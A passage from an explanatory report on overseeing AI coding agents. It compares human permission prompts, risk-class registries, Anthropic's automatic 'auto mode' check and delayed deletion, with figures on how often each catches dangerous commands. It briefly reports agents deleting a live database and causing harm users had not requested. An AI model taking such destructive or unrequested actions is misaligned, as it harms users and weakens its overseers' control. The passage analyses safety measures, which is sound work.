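Using the five classes caught 11 more harmful actions with nine more prompts, but all 11 depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible way to send data out. When the researchers counted such visits as ordinary reading, the number of harmful actions caught fell back to 18. The advantage in this test therefore comes from one rule about disclosure rather than from the five classes in general.

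The software also doesn't reduce the number of prompts, which averages about 1.6 per harmless run. The replay can't show whether a user would have read a prompt and refused, so a prompt can't be counted as a prevented error.

The classifications are uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools with help from AI, and Sufi reviewed a sample of them. Of his 148 ratings, 75 (51%) matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. He approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI proposed them, so the researchers don't treat the 51% as a measure of accuracy or independent agreement.

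The sample included all 31 tools that the registry places in R1, where an agent may act without asking, but only two of Sufi's ratings were R1. If Sufi's higher ratings are right, the registry would let agents act alone too often. If the registry is right, a cautious company would ask its users for many unnecessary approvals. Independent reviewers with a shared rule about what counts as an outside effect could resolve some of the disagreement.

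The recovery experiments are more convincing because the researchers carried out the actions and compared the results. However, they used small artificial files and databases, and did not test what happens when two people change something at the same time. Waghmare and Sufi do not claim that the system reduces harm in practice.

### Can people catch a dangerous command?

Crane wants destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a text message to the owner. This would have given him a chance to stop the deletion. But the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. If the prompt had merely repeated the command, even an expert would not have learned from it that the volume held the live database. The prompt should state what the command does, which data it affects, and whether the user can recover the data, because she needs all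 three to make a good decision.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment on how well people catch dangerous commands in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work and approved the agent's commands. One prompt in each session displayed a clearly dangerous command. The researchers had changed only the displayed text, so nothing dangerous could run.

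The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a second program checks each action and blocks those it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%.

Using both the testers and the automatic check would have added little. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the check let through, so together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The testers also did worse in long sessions, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits Parasuraman's finding that people miss more failures when a system has been consistently reliable. However, the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

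The results call for caution because Anthropic sells Claude Code and published them to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Auto mode also lets the agent work longer without interruption. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual, though they knew that someone was evaluating them. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands this one would have blocked in the same sessions.

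Data from real use point in the same direction. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because people chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

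Anthropic has not published the results by skill level, so we can't tell whether experienced developers do better than beginners. They probably do, but even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the average tester, they would still miss 59%. The difference between the testers and the automatic check is so large that it would probably remain in a more realistic experiment, though it might be smaller.

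An invented example shows why approval should come last. Suppose a dangerous deletion costs 1,000 hours of work if nobody can reverse it and one hour if somebody can, and that delayed deletion allows recovery 95% of the time. With the detection rates from Anthropic's experiment, and assuming that the protections fail independently, the expected losses are:

| Protection | Expected loss per dangerous deletion |
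|---|---|
| None | 1,000 hours |
| Human approval | 864 hours |
| Automatic check | 110 hours |
| Delayed deletion | 51 hours |
| Delayed deletion and human approval | 44 hours |
| Delayed deletion and automatic check | 6 hours |

Once deletion is reversible, asking for approval saves only about seven more hours per dangerous deletion, and it also interrupts the user for every harmless one. Delayed deletion doesn't help with an email to an outsider, so the automatic check and the user's approval matter much more there. An agent that asked for approval only before actions that can't be undone would ask less often, so its user might read the requests.

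### Users who loosen their permissions

Many users have already stopped reading permission prompts or switched them off. Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, so they seem to consider some questions more carefully than others. Plans are easier to understand than commands, and people may also reject a plan because they want a different design, not because it is dangerous.

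By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created rules that let certain commands run without approval. Anthropic says 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow any program written in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It also reports that 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

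These figures don't show whether users felt safe enough to take the risk or were just tired of clicking. They also aren't broken down by skill. An expert may have bypassed the checks in a disposable copy of a project, where an error does no harm, while a beginner may have done it on a live database because a website recommended it.

Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, so a user who once allowed every Python command still has some protection. If the automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. So the hardest decisions still go to the user, sometimes late in a long session. At that point it would be better to pause the agent and show the user the original request, what the agent has changed, and which of those changes she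 can still undo.
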